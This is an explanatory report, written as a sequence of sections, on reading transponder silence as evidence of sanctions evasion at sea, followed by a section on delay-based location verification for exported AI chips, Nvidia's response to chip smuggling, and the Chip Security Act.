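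The Panama Maritime Authority's *Sanction to All Those Vessels of Panamanian Registry* (2020) reprints the message sent to the ship, which asks whether the equipment has a problem and warns that the registry will otherwise investigate. A ship that carries on without answering, or that regularly goes silent, could lose its flag.

Only the alert is automatic, which is sensible because AIS messages sent from mid-ocean are often not received. A system that reacted to every missing AIS signal across 8,000 ships would raise a huge number of false alarms. LRIT is better suited to automatic alerts because the registry knows when each report is due.

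The fine is too small to deter anyone moving a full cargo of sanctioned oil. On the 1.8 million barrels that the *Skipper* loaded in Venezuela, $10,000 comes to about half a cent a barrel. Losing the flag is much more serious, because a ship without one can be boarded, as the *Smyrtos* was by British marines. But the removals that Panama has publicised were based on sanctions lists, so the registry didn't have to decide what a gap meant. By April 2025 it had struck off 107 ships because they or their owners were on international sanctions lists, according to MarineLink's *Panama Establishes Zero-Tolerance Policy for Misuse of its Flag* (2025).

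### When a charterer may walk away

The harshest treatment of gaps came from private contracts. The US advisory recommended that charterers be allowed to end a contract if a ship showed a pattern of switching off its AIS without justification. Companies began writing their own clauses, many of which let the charterer terminate the contract simply because the AIS was not transmitting, according to BIMCO's *AIS Switch Off Clause 2021* (2021). Steamship Mutual's *BIMCO has published an AIS switch off clause* (2021) warns that a party could manipulate such "crude termination provisions". For example, if freight rates had fallen since the contract was signed, a charterer might use a harmless gap to get out of an expensive deal.

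BIMCO, a shipping association that publishes standard contracts, drafted its clause to replace these. The owner promises that it has not knowingly operated AIS outside IMO's guidelines in the six months before the ship reaches its first loading port, and that it won't do so during the charter. A charterer that reasonably believes the owner has broken this promise must ask for an explanation and allow 72 hours for the answer. The parties can agree on different periods.

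Suppose a tracking service tells a charterer at noon on Monday that its tanker stopped transmitting for 17 hours last month near a sanctioned port. The charterer asks why, and the owner has until noon on Thursday to answer. If the owner can show that the master switched off the transponder because of pirates, the matter ends there. If the owner doesn't reply, the charterer still can't terminate the charter for that alone. It has to establish from other sources, such as satellite images, that the crew knowingly switched off the transponder without a good reason.

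Once the charterer has shown that, a single breach is enough. BIMCO chose not to require a pattern, partly because the US advisory never defined one and partly because one deliberate switch-off could lead to sanctions on the owner and expose the charterer too.

The excuses for an AIS gap are generous. Besides safety and piracy, they cover equipment breakdown, a crew that forgets to switch AIS back on after leaving a dangerous area, and an owner who wrongly believed that the guidelines allowed the switch-off. According to BIMCO's notes, the charterer must also prove an intention to evade sanctions, but the clause itself doesn't require this, so a charterer could reasonably dispute it.

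The charterer also promises not to ask the owner to switch off AIS improperly, and not to order a cargo transfer with another ship whose AIS was not operated within the guidelines in the previous six months. The owner can refuse an order for such a transfer. The restriction on transfers may do more against sanctions evasion than the right to terminate, because most of the cases behind the US advisory involved transfers at sea.

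### Whether keeping AIS on is a binding duty

SOLAS requires the ships it covers to keep AIS on. Opinions differ on the exception for safety and security, which is in IMO's guidelines but not in the treaty's rule on AIS. BIMCO treats a master who follows the guidelines as complying with SOLAS. In a resolution, Panama calls deactivation a clear violation of national and international standards and requires the registry's permission beforehand, which the guidelines do not require.

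A master under threat may have no time to ask for permission, so a Panamanian ship could go dark near pirates, comply with the guidelines and its charter contract, and still break its flag state's rule. A flag state can set stricter rules than IMO for its own ships, but Panama's claim that the switch-off also violates international standards is much weaker.

Official guidance also differs on how serious the danger must be. IMO's guidelines leave that to the master's judgement. The Commission's guidance first limits the exception to "imminent danger", then accepts passage through high-risk waters as well. *EU provides further guidance on 11th sanction package in updated FAQs* (Davies, 2023), a summary for a ship insurer's members, quotes "imminent danger" but otherwise mentions only "certain exceptions", so an owner who read only that summary might think the rule was stricter than it is.

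The Danish Maritime Authority's *The Black Sea and the Sea of Azov* recommends that Danish ships in this war zone keep AIS on at all times. A Danish master who switched it off for fear of drones could rely on IMO's guidelines but would be going against the Danish government's advice.

### The cost to honest ships

Shipowners' main complaint is that screening for gaps punishes lawful behaviour. *There can be legitimate reasons for switching off AIS* (Hansson, Brandt and colleagues, 2021) made that point about the spread of improvised charter clauses. The usual reply is that the official rules already exempt lawful switch-offs, and that an honest owner can easily explain one. The owner should have a log entry, and perhaps LRIT positions for the same hours, to show a charterer or insurer where the ship was while the public could not see it.

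An owner's explanation of a gap works well once there is a contract, because BIMCO's clause gives the owner a chance to answer and makes the charterer prove a breach. It helps less before a contract is signed. The US advisory suggests that owners and charterers refuse business with ships that have a history of unjustified manipulation, and a company choosing between two tankers can take the one with the unbroken track without proving anything or asking about the gap, so the other ship's owner may never learn why it lost the job.

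The Hormuz crossings make this worse because they caused repeated gaps on legitimate ships. The *Kiku* went dark on 31 July and again about two weeks later. A tanker that went dark at that rate for six months would have about 13 gaps, all within the period that BIMCO's clause covers. The US advisory tells companies to look for repeated gaps, and frequency is the first AIS factor on the Commission's list. Both allow for gaps with good reasons, but software that only counts gaps would rank the *Kiku* among the worst ships in the trade.

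These texts did not change in the first weeks of the war. BIMCO was still publishing its 2021 clause in March 2026, and in April the European Commission's *Frequently asked questions on the prohibition to access EU ports* (2023) was still dated July 2023. The texts arguably needed little change, since their exceptions were written for dangers such as attacks on shipping. Owners would benefit more from a way to prove that a crossing was lawful, especially one made without the US Navy's help.

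## When silence is evidence

A charterer who turns down the *Kiku* because of the gaps in its track is making a three-step argument. Receivers picked up no signal, so the crew must have switched the transponder off, so they must have been hiding something unlawful. Much of the news coverage of dark fleets relies on the same argument, as does any software that ranks ships by their gaps. Any step can fail while the others hold. Off Alaska, for example, the trawler crews very probably did switch off their transponders, but nothing suggests that they were breaking the law.

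### How far a silence should shift the odds

Bayes' rule tells an analyst how much to change a belief in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25. The rule is then a multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose an analyst thinks that one tanker in five on some route carries sanctioned oil. If those tankers go silent on 60% of voyages and the others on 10%, the ratio is 6. A silence then raises the odds that a tanker is carrying sanctioned oil from 0.25 to 1.5, or a probability of 60%.

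If the other tankers also went silent on 60% of voyages, the ratio would be 1 and the analyst would learn nothing from the silence, however odd it looked. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a signal neutral when it leaves every belief unchanged.

The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. US investigators had long suspected the *Skipper*, so a gap in its track would have left them much surer of wrongdoing than the same gap in the track of a ship they had never heard of, even though the gap would be equally strong evidence in both cases.

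### Whether the ship was silent at all

"No signal" means only that there is no signal in the data the analyst is using. The *Skipper*, for instance, was apparently missing from some public feeds while SkyTruth was still following its false track.

A change of identity can also look like silence. Global Fishing Watch's *Data Caveats* gives the example of the *Gabu Reefer*, one ship that appears in the database as three because the software opens a new record when a ship reports a new identity. The *Gabu Reefer* started transmitting under another MMSI on 22 February 2019, and one of its records ends the next day. An analyst who looked only at that record would see the ship disappear. A change of flag would explain the new number, so the switch need not be suspicious. Records also split when ships stop sending their name and IMO number for a while and transmit only the MMSI.

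This is the easiest step to check. An analyst can look up the IMO number in a register and ask a second data provider whether it has the missing messages. Neither check helps with a ship that has given a false IMO number.

### From a gap to a switch-off

The scores that Welch and colleagues published for their four tests make it possible to put a number on the next step. The precision and the F0.5 score imply a recall of about 0.47, and the tests wrongly flag 3.72% of the other gaps, so the likelihood ratio of a flag is

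0.473 / 0.0372 ≈ 12.7

or about 13. That is strong evidence, but the share of flags that are right still depends on how common switch-offs are among the gaps that the team put through the final test (those of at least 12 hours, far from shore and in good reception).

Suppose 5% of these gaps are real switch-offs. Out of 1,000 gaps, 50 are switch-offs, and the tests flag about 24 of them. The other 950 have innocent causes, and the tests flag about 35 of those. Only 24 of the 59 flags, or about 40%, are right. The table repeats the calculation for other percentages of real switch-offs.

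| Switch-offs among the gaps tested | Flags that are right | Unflagged gaps that are switch-offs anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | Under 1% |
| 5% | 40% | 3% |
| 10% | 59% | 6% |
| 33% | 86% | 21% |
| 50% | 93% | 35% |

The published precision of 86% matches the row for 33%, so about a third of the gaps in the test set must have been switch-offs. Nobody knows the share for the whole ocean. It is probably high beside Argentina's zone and much lower where crews have little reason to hide, so a flag produced by the same rule is stronger evidence of a switch-off in some waters than in others. The last column also shows that a gap without a flag proves little, because the absence of a flag cuts the odds of a switch-off by only about half.

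All of this assumes the three scores come from the same test. Welch and colleagues give them together for the final model, but the F0.5 comes from repeated cross-validation, which scores a model on many splits of the data. The other two may come from a single run. Any resulting error is unlikely to matter much. With a recall from 0.40 to 0.55, the ratio would be between 11 and 15, and the 40% in the example would be between 36% and 44%.

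### From a switch-off to an offence

No comparable scores exist for the last step. Welch and colleagues say they cannot confirm which switch-offs were illegal, and the indirect evidence is mixed. An earlier study they cite found suspected switch-offs on more than half of Chinese vessels in the Northwest Pacific, and estimated that more than half of those vessels' chub mackerel catch went unreported. But a preliminary analysis by Welch's team found no relationship between switch-offs and no-take areas, where vessels fishing illegally would have an obvious reason to hide.

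The recorded location of a gap can mislead. Global Fishing Watch counts a gap as inside a national zone if the gap's average position falls there. It warns users that a boat that goes silent on one side of a zone and reappears on the other may have sailed around it, even though the database places the gap inside. The group also has no national licence lists, so it does not treat a gap inside a national zone as a sign of unauthorised activity.

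The uncertainties multiply. If 40% of flags are real switch-offs and a quarter of switch-offs hide an offence, only one flag in ten marks a hidden offence. The quarter is invented, since nobody has measured the true figure, but both shares would have to be very high before a flag alone could support an accusation.

The Strait of Hormuz in 2026 is the extreme case, because there the lawful ships were going dark too. Suppose that 80% of lawful ships on a route switch off. At most, all of the evaders do the same, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed

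1 / 0.8 = 1.25

If one ship in ten on the route was evading sanctions, a silence would raise the probability from 10% to about 12%. Better detection doesn't help, because the limit applies even to a navy that watched the crew switch off the transponder. On a route where only 2% of lawful ships go dark, the same behaviour by evaders would give a ratio of 50. The measured share of dark crossings in the strait was lower than 80%, at 57% of all transits by one count. If lawful ships went dark at that rate, the limit on the ratio would be about 1.75, which is still very weak evidence.

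Where most lawful ships also go dark, a ship's signal can be stronger evidence than its silence, provided the signal is true. If 95% of evaders and 80% of lawful ships go dark, an evader is a quarter as likely as a lawful ship to stay visible (5% against 20%). Seeing a signal therefore divides the odds that a ship is an evader by four, while silence raises them by only about a fifth.

Repeated silences with the same cause do not count as separate evidence. The *Kiku*'s schedule implies about 13 gaps over six months, all with the same cause. If four lawful captains in five go dark on every crossing and the fifth never does, 13 silences carry exactly as much weight as one, a ratio of 1.25. Treating each gap as fresh evidence would mean multiplying 13 ratios of 1.25 together, which gives about 18 and would make the tanker look like a serious suspect. Repeated gaps from a fishing boat's loose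 antenna cable likewise count only once. A pattern of gaps is informative when an innocent explanation for one gap would not explain the others, for instance when a ship goes quiet near several different sanctioned ports and nowhere else.

### Reading silence as the worst case

Some economists have argued that silence can be damning even if nobody has measured these rates. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates this with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are in it and cannot lie. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". By the same reasoning, a buyer who is told "at least six" should assume that the box holds exactly six.

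The argument also applies to tankers if charterers prefer ships with a known history. The owner with the cleanest record publishes a full track to win business. The ships that remain silent are now worse on average, so the owner with the next-cleanest record publishes too. This continues until only the worst ship is silent, and everyone can infer from its silence that its record is the worst. Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts but not falsify them, and described the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism".

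Both proofs make strong assumptions: the seller knows the truth, the buyer knows that the seller knows it, and speaking costs nothing. In Milgrom's version, the buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom wrote that a model without this check would be worth exploring, but left it to others.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers keep quiet about forecasts that would move the share price without affecting the business. One answer is that shareholders can't tell whether a manager has a forecast. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that the silent party cannot prove a lack of evidence. A manager with bad news can therefore pass for one with no news, so unravelling stops before shareholders read silence as the worst case.

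It is possible to work out where it stops. Suppose that a seller has a probability q of not knowing how many apples are in the box. Sellers who do know will speak if they have at least some number τ, and otherwise stay silent. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, give a general condition that reduces, when speaking is free, to

q × (E − τ) = (1 − q) × ∫ F(x) dx

Here E is the average number of apples, F(x) is the probability that a box holds x or fewer, and the integral runs from the lowest possible number up to τ. The buyer pays for an unlabelled box as if it held τ apples. If every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, the solution is

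τ = 100 × √q / (1 + √q)

When q is zero, τ is also zero, which is Grossman's result. When q is 20%, τ is 31. Even when q is only 1%, every seller with fewer than nine apples can safely say nothing, because buyers can't tell them apart from the few who honestly don't know.

For a ship, q is the chance that its signal could not get through, because no satellite was receiving, messages overlapped or the transponder had failed. With good reception off Argentina and a transponder that was working that morning, q is small and silence is fairly bad news. In the crowded waters of Asia, where satellites lose many messages, q is large and a charterer should hardly think worse of a ship for being silent. A crew whose transponder has blown a fuse is in the same position as Dye's manager, because it can't use the transponder to report the failure.

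Dye assumes that honest parties stay silent only when they cannot speak. Honest ships in the strait could transmit but stayed silent because it was dangerous. Bertomeu and colleagues model both situations as a cost of speaking, which is infinite for a party that cannot speak. A party speaks only if the benefit of being known exceeds the cost. If labelling a box costs as much as 20 apples and q is still 20%, the cut-off rises from 31 apples to 54, so more than half of the sellers who know their number stay silent. Buyers should then pay slightly more for an unlabelled box, 34 apples' worth instead of 31, because some better boxes are now unlabelled too.

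In their model, outsiders can't see how much speaking would harm a particular party. This is true for a trawler skipper with a secret fishing ground. It is much less true in a war, because UKMTO publishes its list of attacks and anyone can look up how dangerous a crossing was. A bank or charterer that ignores that list and assumes the worst about a dark tanker is applying Grossman's argument where its main assumption fails.

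People may also infer too little from silence. In laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, players disclosed their private information when it was good and withheld it when it was bad. The headline of Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* indicates that the people on the receiving end were not suspicious enough. If a system relies on customers to punish unexplained gaps, a guilty ship may therefore keep many of its customers.

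### A clue and a breach are different things

Where the law requires a report, as the VMS rules do, silence can be an offence in itself as well as a clue to something else. The authority then has to show only that the duty applied, that no report came and that no exception covers the case. It doesn't need to estimate the chance of illegal fishing. This is rarely possible with AIS on fishing vessels, because switching it off is usually not an offence.

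A clue can still be useful for deciding where to look. Global Fishing Watch suggests using gaps to direct patrols and to choose which boats to inspect in port. The standard of proof for this can be low. If missing an offender does 20 times as much harm as a wasted inspection, an inspection is worthwhile whenever the chance of an offence is above about 5%. The flag in the earlier example, which marked a hidden offence one time in ten, would meet that threshold. It would be far too weak to justify taking away a licence, because that mistake would ruin an honest crew.

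A duty to report also makes silence a better clue, because honest crews comply with it. If the tracking unit fails on 5% of honest boats in a season, and half of the crews that intend to poach switch theirs off, a silent unit has a likelihood ratio of 10. If crews must then report by other means when the unit fails, and nine in ten honest masters obey, only 0.5% of honest boats are still silent. Some poachers will send false manual reports. If half of those who switched off their units do so, 25% of all poachers are still silent, and the likelihood ratio for complete silence is 50. The poachers who sent false reports escape this test, but a patrol or a satellite image could disprove their reports.

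If the law punishes silence much more lightly than the act it might conceal, as Panama's fine does, a guilty crew will accept the lighter penalty. But if silence carries the same penalty as smuggling, any master with a broken antenna risks being punished as a smuggler. Several of the shipping rules, including BIMCO's charter clause, take a middle course by requiring an explanation for the silence.

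### What makes silence informative

**A clear duty to transmit** matters because, if each flag state sets its own rule and half the fleet is exempt, an analyst who sees no signal can't tell whether the ship was required to send one.

Knowing where signals can be received lets us distinguish a ship that stopped transmitting from one that nobody could hear. The fishing study tested reception for this reason. A system in which each report has a due time, such as VMS or LRIT, is better still.

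Unless **innocent causes are rare**, silence is weak evidence even when the other conditions are met, as the 1.25 shows. Innocent causes can quickly become common, as they did in the Strait of Hormuz, even though neither the equipment nor the rules had changed.

**A fallback channel** defeats Dye's argument because it lets an honest party show that its silence is innocent. A satellite phone does this for a fishing boat, and LRIT could do it for a merchant ship if the owner released the positions. The channel needs a deadline. In the model in *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026), a party with timestamped bad evidence releases it only once it is too old to lower anyone's opinion of the party's present state. A shipowner who can choose when to release past positions has the same incentive to wait.

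Evidence from an independent sensor can lead a crew to reveal an explanation it had been withholding. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) describes investors who learn some bad news on their own, after which managers announce that things are not quite so bad. The announcement shows that the managers had been withholding information. Observers may infer the same about a tanker owner who produces a detailed log only after a satellite image appears in the press, though an owner can reasonably reply that nobody had asked for the log before, if that is true.

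The ship cases meet these conditions to very different degrees:

| Case | Duty to transmit | Reception | Innocent silence | Fallback | Independent sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific tuna boats (VMS) | Clear | Known, since reports have due times | Fairly common faults | Manual reports | Some patrols |
| Squid boats off Argentina (AIS) | Depends on the flag | Good, by estimate | Plausible, such as hiding squid grounds | VMS, which Argentina probably can't see | Argentine coastguard |
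| Chinese boats in North Korean waters (AIS) | Not established | Unknown for boats that never transmit | Common among fishing boats | None open to outsiders | Several kinds of satellite |
| Tankers in the Strait of Hormuz (AIS) | Yes, except in danger | Good outside the strait, with jamming | Usual | Logbook; the US Navy for some | US military surveillance |

No case meets all five, though VMS comes closest. In North Korean waters, the silence added almost nothing to the case against the fleet, which rested on satellite counts and the law on fishing there. An independent sensor can make up for nearly everything else that is missing, but the evidence then comes from the sensor, and the silence is only a reason to use it.

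### When evaders send false signals instead

One objection is that this reasoning defeats itself, because once charterers and port officials treat silence as suspicious, smugglers will broadcast false tracks instead of going silent.

The objection is right about the incentive, and the effect can be large. Suppose that 10% of lawful ships and 50% of evaders go silent, which gives a ratio of 5. Charterers start to reject silent ships, and most evaders switch to false positions, leaving only 5% silent. The ratio is now 0.5. A silent ship is now less likely to be an evader than a ship with no gaps in its record, and an analyst who still uses the old ratio overstates the evidence from silence by a factor of ten. Charterers still reject lawful ships that can't avoid gaps, but the rule now catches few evaders.

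False signals also violate Grossman and Milgrom's assumption that a seller may keep quiet but cannot lie. Grossman handles lying by assuming that sellers back their statements with a warranty, such as a refund if a diamond weighs less than promised. Buyers treat a statement without a warranty as if the seller had said nothing. AIS messages carry no signature and nothing like a warranty, so by this standard a continuous track from an unknown tanker should reassure a buyer no more than a gap would.

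How much an evader gains by lying depends on whether anyone checks the reported position against a satellite image. Satellite radar misses fewer than one in 20 large ships, so an empty image at a large tanker's reported position is at least 20 times as probable if the position is false as if it is true. A single image is therefore stronger evidence than a flag from the fishing study, though it doesn't show whether the crew or an outsider falsified the position. Still, a charterer who pushes evaders to lie instead of going silent makes them easier to expose, as long as somebody buys the images.

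A false position is also more likely to be detected the longer a ship reports it. The *Skipper* reported a false position off Guyana for six weeks, so a radar satellite that passes over every six days would have had about seven chances to show that the ship wasn't there. A crew that needs to hide for only two days, long enough to load at a busy terminal, would have about a two-in-three chance that the satellite never passed over in that time.

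## Location verification for exported AI chips

US export controls bar sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. But once a chip reaches a permitted country, the exporter may have only the buyer's word for where it goes next. Location verification is any check that an exported chip is where its exporter or owner says it is.

### Smuggling and Nvidia's denial

Most of the chips at issue are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by Nvidia, which AI developers use by the thousand. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 the US government still allowed sales of an older chip, the H200, to China case by case, but not of the newer Blackwell generation.

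Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to a place or user the US government did not approve. It often starts with a legal sale. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the GPUs legally. Someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. A shipment may be a handful of GPUs or 10,000 that go straight into a data centre. In 2025 the *Financial Times* found that about $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, after brief stops in Southeast Asian ports. In March 2026 US prosecutors alleged a single scheme worth about $2.5 billion.

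Nvidia long denied that its chips were being diverted. On a trip to Taiwan in 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". But on 3 December 2026 he acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang blamed a complicated supply chain, in which Nvidia sells chips to computer makers and loses track of them several sales later. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as attributing the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer".

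Huang also testified that he had known since 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, was diverting chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang said that Nvidia had still not found proof against it. An investigation is not proof, but the earlier denial, "no evidence," was a strong claim to make while one was open.

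Nvidia had tried to check Megaspeed's chips in person. Computers often sit in boxes at a data centre for weeks or months before anyone sets them up, Huang said, and Nvidia's staff got the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look in all the boxes. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The visits gave Nvidia a useful warning only after the chips had been delivered, and didn't show where any missing chips had gone.

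### How a landmark server limits the distance

Delay-based verification replaces some of these visits with a measurement that uses a landmark server (a trusted computer at a known place) and a secret cryptographic key inside the chip. GPS would work poorly here because its signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

The landmark sends the chip a challenge, which should be a random number that nobody could have predicted. The chip signs the number with its key and sends the result back. The landmark checks the signature, which shows which chip replied, and notes how long the exchange took. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the time puts a ceiling on the distance:

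d ≤ v × (T − s) / 2

Here d is the distance between the landmark and the chip, v is the signal's speed, T is the round-trip time, and s is the shortest time in which the chip could produce a signature. The formula divides by two because the signal travels out and back. A cautious verifier can set s to zero, which loosens the upper bound on d but keeps it valid.

Light travels through ordinary optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore in 4 milliseconds, it can be at most

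200,000 × 0.004 / 2 = 400 km

away. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The chip is therefore not in Hong Kong. If the verifier knows that signing takes at least 1 millisecond, the ceiling drops to 300 km.

Radio links and some new kinds of fibre carry signals faster than ordinary fibre, at close to 300,000 km per second, and a well-funded smuggler might use one. At that speed, a reply that arrives within 4 milliseconds could come from up to 600 km away, but a reply from Hong Kong would still take about 17 milliseconds.

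An AIS message contains whatever position the ship's equipment puts in it, whereas the landmark itself measures the limit on the chip's distance. The chip's owner can add delay, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot remove any. Indirect cable routes and network congestion also add delay, so a chip 50 km from the landmark may look as if it could be 500 km away. The verifier can send many challenges and use only the fastest reply. If 20 replies take between 4 and 11 milliseconds, the 4-millisecond reply sets the limit.

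A slow reply is therefore weak evidence that a chip has moved, since it shows only that the landmark failed to confirm the chip's location. A fast reply is very strong evidence that the chip is near the landmark, provided that the chip sent it.

### Ways to cheat the measurement

The simplest way to fake a chip's location is a relay. A smuggler leaves an ordinary computer in Singapore, which accepts the challenge and forwards it to the real chip in China. This fails because the chip still has to sign the challenge, and the trip to China and back adds to the delay. Collecting signatures in advance also fails, as long as the challenges are random.

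If a smuggler can extract a chip's key, a computer near the landmark can use it to sign responses while the chip runs in Shenzhen. The threat is more serious if the attack scales. If each chip has to be opened in a laboratory, diverting 10,000 GPUs takes 10,000 extractions, but a single software flaw that exposes the keys could be enough for the whole shipment.

The landmark also has to be where the verifier thinks it is. If an insider moved a Singapore landmark to China, or gave a smuggler its credentials, chips in China would appear to be close to Singapore. Renting landmarks from a large cloud company makes this less likely, but the verifier then has to trust that company and its staff.

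None of these attacks is needed if the chip is switched off, because it then cannot respond. A landmark would get no response from boxed chips, such as those at Megaspeed's data centres, whether they were in a Malaysian storeroom or on a ship to China.

### Accuracy in practice

Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, which is slightly older than the H200. They used landmark servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial service, so they did not need to build a network for the test. Transformer describes the demonstration as successful but does not report its accuracy.

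Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). By the formula above, 32 km corresponds to a round trip of about 0.3 milliseconds, which leaves very little time for detours or slow equipment.

That is far more precise than needed to show that a chip in Singapore has not gone to China, but too coarse to show which building the chip is in. It may not even show whether the chip is in Singapore or Malaysia, because the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru is just across a narrow strait. A distributor could move chips from an approved data centre to an unapproved one nearby without changing the result.

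Approved locations near China are harder to verify. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would have to receive a chip's reply in little more than a millisecond to rule out China. A landmark in Singapore would be too far away to do this. IAPS estimates that a working system would need 100 to 500 landmarks near the world's main data centres.

### Nvidia's own software

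According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), Nvidia's free Fleet Intelligence software already uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised locations. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

On 30 November 2026, three days before the hearing, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the software. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that buy GPUs and rent out their computing power. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia presented the move as a way to combat "possible smuggling and diversion" and was also setting up a team for national security and global intelligence. Faisal says the software can track processors for US government audits.

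This is a real change for a company that had recently denied the problem, but Nvidia gave no start date. The requirement also applies to customers that Nvidia knows and can refuse to supply. In the route Grunewald describes, the buyer is a shell company that plans to disappear, so it has no reason to install the software. The software could still help if a neocloud resold some of its chips, because those chips would stop reporting or would report from a different place. It would help less if a dishonest customer could falsify the data from its own servers, which is a bigger concern for the server data than for a properly signed and timed reply.

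Nvidia has other ways to pressure these customers. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Nvidia now asks neoclouds for lists of their own customers before it allocates GPUs, and can take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule. Nvidia has not published these terms.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

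The Chip Security Act would require some form of location verification for advanced data-centre chips sent abroad. Its sponsors have rewritten it several times. The table compares the original bill with two later drafts: the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) and Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a proposal to add the measure to the annual defence bill.

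| Version | Deadline for the requirement | What counts as a check | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 180 days after enactment | Location verification built into the product | Licence holders must promptly report credible information about diversion or tampering |
| July 2025 draft | One year | Audits, certifications, pings or other methods | The same |
| June 2026 amendment | One year | Audits, attestations, pings or other methods | The Commerce Department may require a report when a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted |

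The later texts accept four kinds of check. Someone can periodically audit or count the chips at the approved site. A company headquartered in the United States, or another that the Commerce Department considers reliable, can attest that it has all its chips, if it keeps them under continuous and secure control. A landmark server can ping the chips. The department can also accept any other method that shows "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, meaning a country under a US arms embargo or one that the department adds.

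Attestation would suit large American cloud companies, which own and run their data centres abroad and could avoid pings. A Malaysian distributor would probably have to accept audits or pings. Huizenga's amendment lets the department vary requirements by region and company according to the risk of diversion, so the department could concentrate stricter checks on the routes that smugglers use.

Under the 2025 drafts, a licence holder had to report a chip only if the holder had positive evidence of a problem, for example that the chip was in the wrong place, that another user had it or that someone had tried to disable the check. A chip that merely stopped responding might not have had to be reported. The 2026 text would cover far more cases, because the department could demand a report for every chip that a check fails to confirm, after a reasonable time for verification or repair. But the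 text says only that the department "may" impose a reporting duty, whereas the earlier drafts made one compulsory.

Huizenga's amendment also sets a timetable for the department. If the President signed the measure at the end of December 2026, a report to Congress on the available methods would be due in late July 2027, proposed rules in late September, and final rules at the end of the year. The department would assess possible improvements by the end of 2028. It could require them within two years of completing that assessment, which might mean the end of 2030.

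*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that these deadlines are much too long and objects to the word "periodic" in the audit provision. Predictable inspection dates give a dishonest owner time to move the evidence, so visits should be random or at very short notice. Rehman has no legal background and was reading the March 2026 version, but the amendment keeps the same word, and the point about notice is a good one. The department could fix this in its rules without changing the bill. It could also move faster, because the deadlines are maximums.

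The amendment also limits the checks to chips that are designed or marketed for data centres and are outside the United States. A chip becomes subject to the requirement when someone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so the requirement apparently would not cover a chip that left the United States before the rules took effect and stayed with the same owner. The department could still use a separate power in the bill to verify the location and ownership of exported chips and keep a record of who has each one.

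### Through Congress to the defence bill

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and a bipartisan group including Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a House version. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026.

The Chip Security Act still had to pass Congress after its unanimous committee vote, so supporters looked for a larger bill to attach it to. The National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy for the year, was an attractive choice because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Huizenga offered the Chip Security Act as an amendment in June. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*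 (2026), but the two chambers still had to agree on a final text.

The scandal at Nvidia helped. It involved Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang says she is not a spy. On 12 November House Speaker Mike Johnson said consensus was growing in Congress for limits on chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

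Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and he gave it on 3 December, shortly before opening the hearing with Huang. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two related measures. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment.

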